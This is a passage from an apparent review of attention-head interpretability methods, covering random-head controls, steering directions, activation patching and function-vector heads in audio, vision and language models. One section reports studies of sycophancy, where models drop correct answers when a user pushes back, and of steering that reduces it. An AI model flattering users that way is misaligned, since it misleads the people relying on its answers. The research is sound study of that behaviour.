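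With larger sets, the range shrank in Ultravox, from 64 points with 29 heads to 26 with 71, but grew in Qwen2-Audio, from 2.5 points with 34 heads to 16 with 66. Larger sets might be expected to vary less because they average over more heads. Das doesn't explain why the range grew in Qwen2-Audio, so a researcher has to measure the spread for each model and set size. Where the selected heads lead by 50 points or more, as all the shared heads do against their average control, one random draw would have led to the same conclusion as five.

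Das gives no confidence interval for the difference between a selected set of heads and a random one. Researchers usually compute such intervals by resampling the test items, which estimates how much the difference between two particular sets might change with other items. But most of the uncertainty comes from which random heads were drawn, and resampling the items doesn't measure that.

### Different scores select different heads

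A comparison with random heads tests the selection method as well as the model, and small changes in that method can produce a very different list of heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, published by Md Abdul Kadir and Daniel Sonntag in October 2026, examines this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The study concerns how such models use visual evidence, so it doesn't show where a language model stores facts or how it comes to prefer an answer, though the same design would work for either question.

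Kadir and Sonntag scored every head by how much it attends to the part of an image that a question is about, and kept the top 100 of 1,152. They varied three details of the score:

- **The question:** it identified part of the image by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.").
- **The tokens whose attention counts:** these were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
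- **The images:** these were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

Combining two question types, three token positions and two kinds of image gives 12 ways of choosing heads. The table shows how many of the top 100 heads stay the same when one of these changes.

| What changes | Median heads shared | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
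| Question type | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 | 36–79 |

The score is thus very repeatable, but half of the list depends on which tokens the researcher reads attention from. One published method finds "gaze heads" by using questions about position and reading attention from the last token. Another finds "visual retrieval heads" by using descriptions and reading attention from the question or answer tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, only two heads were in both the top 20 gaze heads and the top 20 visual retrieval heads found from the question tokens.

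Das found a similar dependence in audio models, using two scores to rank heads. Mass is the share of a head's total attention that lands on the speaker in question, and selectivity is the share of its audio attention that does. Suppose head A gives each of six speakers 0.10 of its attention, while head B gives the speaker in question 0.05 and the other five 0.002 each. Head A ranks first by mass (0.10 to 0.05), but head B ranks first by selectivity (0.83 to 0.17) because A attends to all six speakers equally. The top 100 heads by mass and the top 100 by selectivity shared 69 heads in Qwen2-Audio, 37 in SALMONN and 4 in Ultravox.

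In Ultravox, steering the heads with the highest mass succeeded on 1.7% of trials, compared with 8.0% without steering. Das draws no conclusion about whether mass selects worse heads than random selection does, because none of the random sets came from the right depth. The highest-mass heads are in layer 6 on average, while the random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selectivity heads, which average layer 23. Two of the ten random sets also had success rates of 1.7% or lower.

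### Needed by the model, but no better for steering

Kadir and Sonntag gave all 12 selections two tests on ImageNet photographs, which they hadn't used for selection. The first measures whether the model needs the heads. They stopped the heads from attending to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about what it shows, and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct letter. They then subtracted the fall on a mismatched image that shows none of the options:

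necessity = fall with the matching image − fall with the mismatched image

The second measures whether the heads can steer the answer. The model saw four photographs in a two-by-two grid and a question with one correct letter. Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend to the correct photograph in one run and to a wrong one in another:

steering = P(correct letter | heads directed to the correct photograph) − P(correct letter | heads directed to a wrong photograph)

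The table gives the results of both tests. The numbers in brackets are averages over 20 layer-matched random sets. For necessity, the random-set averages were all within 0.004 of zero.

| Question, and tokens whose attention counts | Necessity: comics | Necessity: photos | Steering: comics | Steering: photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
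| Position, question | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Position, answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Description, last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
| Description, question | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Description, answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

Two selections, both using descriptions and the question tokens, scored higher on necessity than any of 250 random sets. They were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random averages, and p is 0.048 for each after correction for 12 tests. The other selections were compared with only 20 random sets, so none of them could have been significant after that correction.

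Further checks make it unlikely that the effect of masking these heads comes simply from general damage to the model. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002, so how much a head attends to images doesn't explain the effect. Kadir and Sonntag also tried sets meant to cause general damage, such as three whole layers or 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025.

No selection steered convincingly better than its random sets. The p-values ran from 0.14 to 1.0, and individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The selection most necessary to the model scored 0.148 on steering, against a random average of 0.147. Earlier work tested gaze heads and visual retrieval heads against only one random set each. With this much spread, a single set could have made either selection look excellent or useless.

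Averaging the random sets can also mislead. The heads selected with descriptions, question tokens and comics scored 0.173, well above the 95% interval for the random average (−0.176 to 0.003), but two of the 20 random sets did at least as well. The interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it narrows as more sets are drawn, even though individual sets still vary as much. A selected set is better compared with the range of individual random scores.

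The same problem affects their comparison on a set of pointing tasks. The selected set scored 0.139 on steering and one random set scored 0.102, a difference with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 880 items. That is strong evidence that these two sets differ. But with only one random set, a rank test of whether the selected set beats random sets in general can't give a p-value below 0.5.

Steering may have failed to separate the selected heads from random ones because the intervention was so strong. Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores for one photograph and subtracted 10,000 for the others, which almost completely determines where a head attends. In a pilot that used 3 instead of 10,000, the two most necessary selections each scored above all five of their random sets (0.869 against a random average of −0.103, and 0.789 against 0.204). With only five random sets, p can't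 fall below 0.17, but these gaps are much larger than any advantage over random heads at full strength.

Das measured how strong steering affects attention in Ultravox. At a strength of 2, 82% of the attention that the target speaker gained came from the other speakers, as intended. At a strength of 5, where the success rate had almost levelled off, only 17% did. The rest came from the prompt text and from the first token, which receives a lot of attention that carries no information about the input. Strong steering therefore disrupts much more than the heads' choice between speakers. Das's selected heads still beat every random set at a strength of 10,000, though, so strong steering doesn't always hide the difference between them.

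The necessity result holds fairly well in other models. Kadir and Sonntag tested 25 selections based on question or answer tokens in five more vision-language models, and each beat the one random set it was compared with. The 25 comparisons aren't independent, because selections within a model share many heads. Counting each model only once, five wins out of five would happen by chance one time in 32. The last-token selections don't fail in every model. In Qwen3.5 9B, one scored 0.223 on necessity, about the same as the other selections.

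### What five random sets can show

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looked for groups of heads without choosing a task in advance. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head focused on some position more sharply than it usually does, and then clustered heads that tended to focus on the same inputs. The test of a cluster was to zero its heads and compare the change in loss with the changes from five random sets of equal size. The table reports

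z = (change with selected heads − average change with random heads) / standard deviation across the random sets

A positive change in loss means worse predictions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Random sets (average ± SD) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
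| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

In OLMo and Pythia, each group did more damage than any of its five random sets. The rank test gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17, for each of the four results, while the z-scores range from 1.8 to 36.4. The z-scores take into account how far each result is from the random ones, but they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only five numbers. If random effects follow a normal curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the z-score of 2.1 for Pythia could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 3.4. Allowing for this uncertainty raises its one-sided p-value from 0.02, the value under a normal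 distribution, to about 0.07.

The z of 36.4 is so high mainly because the random sets happened to give results within about 0.1 of each other. The ten selected heads raised the loss by 1.44, less than the five heads in the first row did. With the first row's standard deviation, the same result would give a z of 2.3. Xu makes the same point and warns against reading the 36.4 as the strongest effect.

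The heads' depth may also inflate this z-score. All ten are in OLMo's first two layers, but the stated procedure draws random heads from the whole model. On artificial sequences, Xu drew random heads from the same layer as the selected ones, and removing five random heads from layer 0 raised the loss by 0.60 on average. So removing any heads from the earliest layers may do a lot of damage, and only a comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the 1.44 is specific to these ten.

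In Pythia on natural text, the z for loss is only 2.0, but the z for the correct token's logit is −52.5. Xu concludes that later components largely make up for the removed heads, so the overall prediction barely suffers. A simpler possibility is that the other tokens' logits fell too. The correct token's logit fell by 3.0, but lowering every token's logit by that amount would leave the predictions unchanged, because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. Without the other logits, one can't tell how much of the drop affects the prediction. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, which is clearer evidence that the heads matter.

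Xu sorted OLMoE's inputs by how the router handled them, then clustered heads within one class of 637 inputs. These clusters agreed with known head types better than clusters from randomly sorted inputs did, by 3 standard deviations, so the pattern was probably real. But removing the group of heads found this way lowered the loss by 0.65 on those inputs and by 1.25 on the rest, far more than removing random heads did.

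Xu suggests that these heads mostly add noise. The model may instead have been overconfident at these positions, and zeroing the heads may have made it less certain, which can lower the loss without improving its top answers. Accuracy on the 637 inputs did fall slightly, by 1.7 points. Either way, the group is unusual compared with random heads but doesn't support the behaviour. Someone who looked only at the size of the z-score would have counted the group as a success.

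### What a win or a loss against random heads implies

If removing selected heads lowers accuracy much more than removing random heads from the same layers, the selected heads matter more than most, but they may be only part of the mechanism. For *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a small model six times from different random starting points to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. In one of the six models, removing four selected heads from the last two layers lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%, which by the usual standard localizes the behaviour in the four selected heads. But removing four first-layer heads, which Xu had selected in another of the six models, lowered accuracy to 25.1%.

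A layer-matched control could not have revealed those first-layer heads, because it draws only from the layers of the selected set. Drawing from the whole model would not have helped much either, since there are more than nine million ways to pick four of the other 124 heads. Random sets show what typical heads do, and the best alternative set is not typical. A researcher looking for that set has to remove the selected heads and search again, or keep only the selected heads and see whether the behaviour remains.

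Kadir and Sonntag's most necessary selection also didn't account for the whole signal. Cutting off its 100 heads from the image lowered the probability of the correct answer from 99.5% to 88.3%, so the model could still get most of the information it needed by other routes. The effect also tended to grow with the number of heads, from 0.015 for the top 20 to 0.126 for 100 and 0.145 for 160, although it dipped to 0.092 for 140. The signal therefore seems more likely to be spread unevenly across many heads than to sit in a few.

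Selected heads can outperform random heads even if not every selected head is needed. When Das steered the three models with random subsets of about two thirds of the 100 selected heads, steering succeeded on 94%, 92% and 86% of trials on average, compared with 98%, 99% and 91% for the full sets.

When selected heads do no better than random heads, the result is harder to interpret. The signal may be spread across many heads, so that any large enough set contains part of it. If 400 of 1,000 heads each carried an equal part, a random set of 100 would contain about 40 of them, give or take 5, and random sets would all have similar, clearly positive effects. The steering results in Qwen3-VL-8B don't fit this pattern. The effects of random sets from the same layers differed by as much as 1.1, and some sets steered the model the wrong way. A blunt intervention seems a better explanation for these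 results than an evenly spread signal, especially given the pilot at low strength.

An intervention can also be too small to have a detectable effect. Kadir and Sonntag tested groups of 71 to 91 heads, each shared by a question-token selection and one other selection, and found that the model needed them. When they cut these groups down to random subsets of 9 to 29 heads, the effect disappeared. Testing only one of those subsets would have shown no difference from random heads, even though every head in it came from a group that the model needs. Finding no difference is also less informative if the random heads are also given an advantage, for instance if the researcher steers each one along a direction fitted to its activations.

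Finally, the score may have picked the wrong heads. All four last-token selections failed the main necessity test in Qwen3-VL-8B, but all four question-token selections, tested on the same model and images, beat their 20 random sets. If Kadir and Sonntag had measured attention only from the last token, the usual place to look for heads that write an answer, they would have found no set of 100 heads more necessary than random ones.

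## Steering heads and moving their outputs between prompts

A researcher who steers a head by adding a vector chooses both the head and the vector's direction, and either choice could explain the result. A control that steers random heads instead tests only the choice of head.

Suppose a probe with weights w predicts the answer preference δ from a head's mixture of values z. A common form of steering replaces z with

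z + α · σ · w / ‖w‖

before the head multiplies it by its output matrix. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along w, and α sets the strength, so α = 2 is a push of two standard deviations. If δ rises, the researcher can steer the same head along a random direction to see whether the direction mattered. Steering a random head, along a direction fitted to that head, shows whether the choice of head mattered. Steering a random head along a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size does.

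### Why a random direction is a fair control

A random vector of the same length disturbs the head as much as the fitted one but points in an almost unrelated direction. The cosine between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a head with 128 dimensions, the size used in many models with seven or eight billion parameters, the cosine between a random direction and the fitted one has a typical size of about 0.09. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/128. If the axes are rotated so that the fitted direction is the first axis, the cosine is the vector's first entry, which has a typical size of √(1/128). About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17. If δ responds in proportion to movement along the fitted direction, a random push should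 therefore have about 9% of the effect of an equally large push along that direction, and it should move δ the wrong way as often as the right way.

The random vector is a weak control because a head's activations usually vary far more along some directions than others, while a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them, including many that later layers may hardly use. A fitted direction could therefore beat a random one without having any special connection to δ. Fitting the probe to shuffled values of δ and steering along the resulting direction would be a stricter control, because it keeps the fitting procedure and removes only the link to δ.

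### The answer preference in Qwen3 4B

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues tested both choices on yes-or-no questions about sums. In their screen of Qwen3 4B, the best head's readout reached a correlation of 0.969 with δ when the question was whether a sum of four numbers is even. The best correlation was 0.913 when they reworded the prompt, 0.939 when the answers were "affirmative" and "negative", and 0.890 when the model had to compare two sums. These figures come from the same states used to fit the readouts, so they are probably too high, but many heads clearly contained the information.

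They then steered heads at a strength of 16 on held-out states. A shift is positive if δ moved in the intended direction, and a flip is a change in the preferred answer.

| Heads and direction | Mean shift in δ | Median shift | Moved as intended | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top heads, fitted direction | 0.026 | 0.026 | 59.7% | 0.9% |
| Random heads, fitted direction | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
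| Top heads, random direction | −0.020 | −0.002 | 48.8% | 1.0% |

The direction seems to have mattered. Steering along fitted directions moved δ the intended way more often than steering along random directions, which did so about half the time, as expected by chance. The choice of head made no visible difference. The mean shift was 2.7 times as large for random heads as for top heads, but the medians were almost equal, so a minority of states with large shifts must account for the gap, and the result is better read as a tie. No condition changed the preferred answer more often than a random push did.

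Zhang and colleagues conclude that readout strength is not the same as causal sensitivity, and that information about the preference is distributed across many heads. The results support the first conclusion well. They support the second only in the sense that one can read the preference from many heads, which the screen had already shown. This test can't show whether many heads also produce the preference.

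Zhang and colleagues call the test exploratory, and their table omits confidence intervals and the number of states. If the states were independent, the gap between 59.7% and 63.4% would reach two standard errors with about 1,400 states per arm, and the gap between 59.7% and 48.8% would do so with about 170. States from the same answer are not independent, so the actual numbers needed are higher, and the main experiment contained only 352 answers.

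The test also had little chance of finding a special head, because even steering the whole residual stream barely moved δ. Zhang and colleagues steered the stream along a fitted direction at layer 24, and the mean shift grew from 0.017 at a strength of 1 to 0.115 at a strength of 8. At the highest strength, 68% of states moved in the intended direction and 1.6% flipped. The average margin between the two answers was 2.58, so the mean shift was less than 5% of what would make them equally likely. At that margin, it would lower the probability of the preferred answer from about 93.0% to 92.2%. A separate check of their scoring code found an absolute error of 0.125, which is larger than every mean shift in the table, although random errors of that size would partly cancel over many states.

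Several explanations other than a distributed mechanism remain:

- **The heads that read the preference best may not write it.** Late heads can score well just by copying, so a small group of writers could exist elsewhere in the ranking.
- **The model can read the answer again from its own text.** In these tasks it writes out intermediate results, such as the total and whether it is even, before the verdict. A push to one head leaves those words in place for other heads to read.
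- **The heads may work only together.** Steering them separately would then show little.
- **The fitted direction may predict δ without being the one that later layers use.**

Steering groups of heads would help distinguish these possibilities. If each top head independently added 0.026 to δ, steering 50 at once would shift it by about 1.3, half the average margin. A much smaller shift would count against a simple additive signal along these directions, while a much larger one would suggest the heads depend on one another.

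### Inference-Time Intervention

Work on truthfulness gives some reason to doubt the fitted directions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely cited method for steering attention heads. They trained a probe on each head of LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For many heads, the probe did no better than the 50% expected by chance. The probe on the best head, in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate on answers it had not seen.

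Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy, kept the top 48 of 1,024, and pushed each in a "truthful" direction at every token the model generated. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer, so their main measure multiplies the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. Stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful.

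They compared three ways to choose the direction: the probe's weights, the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers, and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from pairs of opposing answers without being told which is true. The difference of averages worked much better than the probe's weights.

A head with two entries shows how this can happen. Let s be +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and let n be noise that affects both entries:

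a = s + n, b = n

The best probe computes a − b, which cancels the noise and gives s exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The averages for true and false answers differ only in a, so the difference of averages points along (1, 0). Suppose later layers read a + b. Pushing along the probe's direction then changes nothing downstream, because it raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Pushing along the difference of averages works because it raises a and leaves b alone.

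Zhang and colleagues steered along the weights of ridge probes, which could explain some of their small effects. Steering the same heads in Qwen3 4B along the difference of averages instead would show whether it does.

*Inference-Time Intervention* compares steering directions on the same 48 heads, so the comparison can't show whether those heads were a good choice. The main reason Li and colleagues give for using few heads is to disturb the model as little as possible. They also found that a second probe at right angles to the first still did better than chance, so even within one head, the information about truth did not lie along a single direction.

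### Does it matter which heads one steers?

Several later papers reach different conclusions about the choice of heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested whether a small set of heads was enough to steer a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It fitted a small neural network to each of the 960 heads of DeepSeek 7B Chat and measured R², the share of variation that each network explained. No head's R² reached 0.10. The top 526 heads were needed to reach 80% of the sum of the positive R² values, and the top 48 made up only 15.8%.

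These figures count against a sharply localized signal, but they are hard to interpret as shares of the information. If every head contained a copy of the same information, the sum would count it 960 times, although it could be read from any one head. The signal is also not evenly spread. If it were, 48 heads would hold 5% of the total rather than 15.8%, and reaching 80% would take 768 heads rather than 526.

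*HalluTracer* (2026) predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be truthful, and reports that the choice of head makes only a modest difference. Like the CORAL analysis, this result concerns reading from heads rather than steering them.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steers attention heads when instructions of different priority conflict. Steering heads chosen by direct logit attribution worked much better in every setting than steering a random half of all heads, which made outputs collapse about 17 times as often. Steering the heads that attribution had not chosen was even worse than steering the random half, and in some settings worse than not steering. This is evidence that some heads are better targets than others, but not that a handful is enough, because the random control contained half of the model's heads.

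These two groups of researchers chose their heads differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Direct logit attribution selects heads by their direct effect on the output logits, while probing selects them by how well the signal can be decoded from their activations. In Qwen3 4B, steering the heads that ranked highest under probing worked no better than steering random heads.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that whether selected heads have more effect than others can depend on the model. It steered the selected heads to make a maths problem register as easier, and steered other heads with activations of similar length as a control. A separate probe measured the change. In a Llama model, the selected heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.273, compared with 0.056 for the control heads. In a DeepSeek model, the selected heads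 lowered it by 0.653, while the control heads raised it by 0.537. But in a Qwen model, the control heads lowered it slightly more than the selected ones, by 0.158 compared with 0.135. Testing only one of these models could therefore have suggested either that the selected heads matter more than others or that they don't. The probe's prediction could also change without any change in how the model solves the problem.

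### Sycophancy heads

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. It involves both factual and preference signals, since a sycophantic model may recall the right answer and then give another. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model answers correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer.

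They trained probes on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to tell such switches from cases where the model kept its answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and one on MLP output reached 97.3%. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy. They steered each kind of component away from sycophancy along the probe's direction. The table shows how often the model gave up a correct answer after the user's challenge.

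| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, pushing the heads along the probe direction lowered the rate by 27 points, but a random push lowered it by 9, so about 18 points of the drop can be credited to the probe direction itself.

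The samples are small. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, about half of which each model first answered correctly. If so, steered Llama gave up 21 of 84 correct answers, and 38 of 89 under a random push, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For Gemma, the counts are 31 of 90 and 37 of 82, a gap of 1.4 standard errors. Genadi and colleagues also tried many combinations of strength and number of heads, which makes a good result for attention heads somewhat more likely by chance.

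The effect was smaller on other benchmarks. In Gemma, steering lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC. In Llama, it lowered the rate from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about as much as the written instruction did (58.3%), and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

The study controls for the choice of direction better than for the choice of heads. It has no clear comparison with random heads steered along directions fitted to them, the comparison that came out as a tie in Qwen3 4B. Steering attention heads worked better than steering MLPs or the residual stream in these experiments, but other heads might have worked as well as the chosen ones. In Gemma, the residual stream had the most accurate probe but steering it had almost no effect, which again shows that an accurate probe doesn't imply effective steering.

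Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy directions with the truthful directions from *Inference-Time Intervention*. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both, and the average cosine between the two directions was −0.22, which they describe as a mild opposition between largely separate features. But they steer away from sycophancy, and that reversed direction has a cosine of +0.22 with truthfulness, so the two interventions overlap a little. Their effects still differed, as steering Gemma towards truth improved both its first and second answers but hardly changed how often it gave in.

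*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) separates three forms of sycophancy and finds that they use many of the same heads. For one form, injecting a few directions into the residual stream reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, but the paper found no head dedicated to it. Shared and general-purpose heads computed it together. A few directions can therefore be enough to steer a behaviour even when no small group of heads produces it, so successful steering is weak evidence about how many heads are involved.

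### Moving a head's output into another prompt

Activation patching avoids the need to fit a direction, because it inserts an output that the head actually produced on another prompt. If a head carries "add" in one prompt, its output should make the model add when inserted into a prompt that asks for subtraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used this as the last of four tests:

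1. **Necessity:** does zeroing the head damage this task more than others?
2. **Decodability:** can a probe read from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for?
3. **Repair within a prompt:** after zeroing the head everywhere, does restoring its normal output at some positions undo the damage?
4. **Transfer:** does the head's output from one prompt make the model carry out that prompt's operation in another?

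Quirke applied them to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke used factual recall only for comparison, so the results are about how a head might carry an operation, not where a model stores facts.

The clearest case is time arithmetic in Qwen, where zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the output of the most important head, L0H0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The head evidently acts while the model processes the question. A probe could also decode task information from the selected heads.

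In the transfer test, for example, the target prompt might be "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" (answer 2:00), and the source prompt might be the same question with "after" in place of "before" (answer 8:00). If L0H0 carries the instruction to add, inserting its output from the source prompt into the model's run on the target prompt should make 8:00 more likely. On prompts of this kind, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

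Quirke then took the output from a source prompt that uses the same operation as the target but differs in other ways. This patch can't switch the operation, yet it raised the source's answer by 1.338, a factor of 3.8. The first result is therefore not evidence that the head transferred addition. Answers from the source prompt, answers that fit its operation and impossible times all became more likely, and the model ranked the correct answer first less often. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the source prompt.

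This is plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, where attention heads can read only the tokens and their positions. Its output mixes information about the words and numbers in the prompt, so inserting it into another prompt would probably carry some of those words and numbers over.

Other heads passed the repair test, but moving their outputs to another prompt had almost no effect. In Llama, restoring L0H5 at the prompt positions repaired all of the damage on questions about digits, but patching its output into another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by 0.001. L25H12 in Mistral gave the same results on questions about dates. In Quirke's main comparison, all eight heads or sets of heads that repaired the damage when restored at the prompt positions failed the transfer test.

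Heads that are necessary for a task may not be specific to it. The top arithmetic head in Qwen, L23H12, looked selective in the first screen. But on a larger set of 120 prompts, zeroing the five selected arithmetic heads lowered exact accuracy by 9.2 points and accuracy on a control task by 10.0 points. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which five heads affected copying more than any of 1,000 random draws of heads, but the difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was within the normal range for random heads.

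Quirke does not treat the failed transfers as proof that no head carries an operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the results for heads lack a complete set of intervals. Moving one head's output may also be too weak an intervention when the target prompt explicitly states a different operation, because every other head still processes those words. Kahardipraja and colleagues found with their "parametric heads" that at least some factual signals do survive a move to another prompt.

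### Function-vector heads

The best-known heads whose outputs work in a new context are function-vector heads. They matter for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", it should continue with "short". Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that a single vector can represent such a task. Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without examples.

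Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the heads that supply these vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average:

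score(h) = P(right answer | shuffled examples, head h set to its average) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

A high score means the head's average output from other prompts restores some of the missing task information. They computed the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

The paper then tested whether models need the top heads. It chose the heads using 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. Replacing the top heads' outputs with averages damaged in-context learning far more than doing the same to random heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so the group that passed tests of both necessity and transfer is small.

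Yin and Steinhardt also compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Many researchers had regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each type had none in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Knocking out one type could therefore partly disable the other.

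To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed only induction heads that were not in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not in the top 2% for induction still did a lot of damage. In the original test, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, so a comparison with random heads alone would have missed this difference between the two kinds of heads.

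The outcome also depended on how in-context learning was measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

For factual recall, these heads would carry only the relation, such as a vector for "give the capital of this country". The model still has to combine that vector with "France" to get "Paris", and the same vector should work for Japan.

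Quirke used a function vector to check that the transfer method could detect a portable signal. Adding the vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The shuffled examples in Yin and Steinhardt's score are more like the open prompt, because they give the model no clear competing task. Function-vector heads are therefore compatible with the failed transfers, since a head may be able to supply a missing instruction but not override one that is present.

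The usual way of choosing these heads, testing them one at a time, ignores how their effects depend on one another, as Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They instead add a vector to the residual stream and train it directly to produce the right answers, without extracting it from heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors gave higher accuracy than function vectors at every layer and sometimes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with examples in the prompt. They also worked in late layers and at other token positions.

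This makes trained vectors useful for controlling a model, but less reliable as evidence of where the model normally stores information. If training can find an effective vector for almost any layer, success at one layer doesn't show that the information is stored there.

### Dormant pathways

A fitted or trained direction can change the output through a "dormant" pathway, one that has no causal role in the model's original behaviour. Quirke cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda that demonstrated this for subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

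A head can contain perfect information about truth without affecting the answer on ordinary prompts. Suppose its activation is (a, b), where a is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore a. Later layers would raise δ by 4b if b changed, but b is always 0 on ordinary prompts.

Now patch from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along v is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

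(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and δ rises by 4. The difference in a determined how far to push, and the push in b changed the answer. The patch therefore did not move the model's judgement from one statement to the other, although it appears to have done so.

A random-direction control would not reveal the problem. In a real head with 128 entries, most random directions have only a small component along either of the relevant entries, so they would have little effect and the diagonal would look special. A random-head control might also miss the problem if other heads lack such a combination.

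Patching the entire activation does reveal it. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves b at 0, and δ doesn't change. Patching a or b separately doesn't change δ either. A large effect from patching one direction but none from patching the whole activation is therefore a warning sign, although effects that cancel within the head could produce the same pattern. Another check is whether the patched values occur on ordinary prompts, which b = 1 never does here.

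Patching a head's full output, as Quirke did, avoids this illusion within the head because the head produces that output on some prompt. Steering along a probe's weights could still create the illusion. The sycophancy results and *Inference-Time Intervention* show that steering certain heads can change a model's answers, but that alone doesn't establish that the same heads determine the answers without steering.

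## Whether a single head is the right unit

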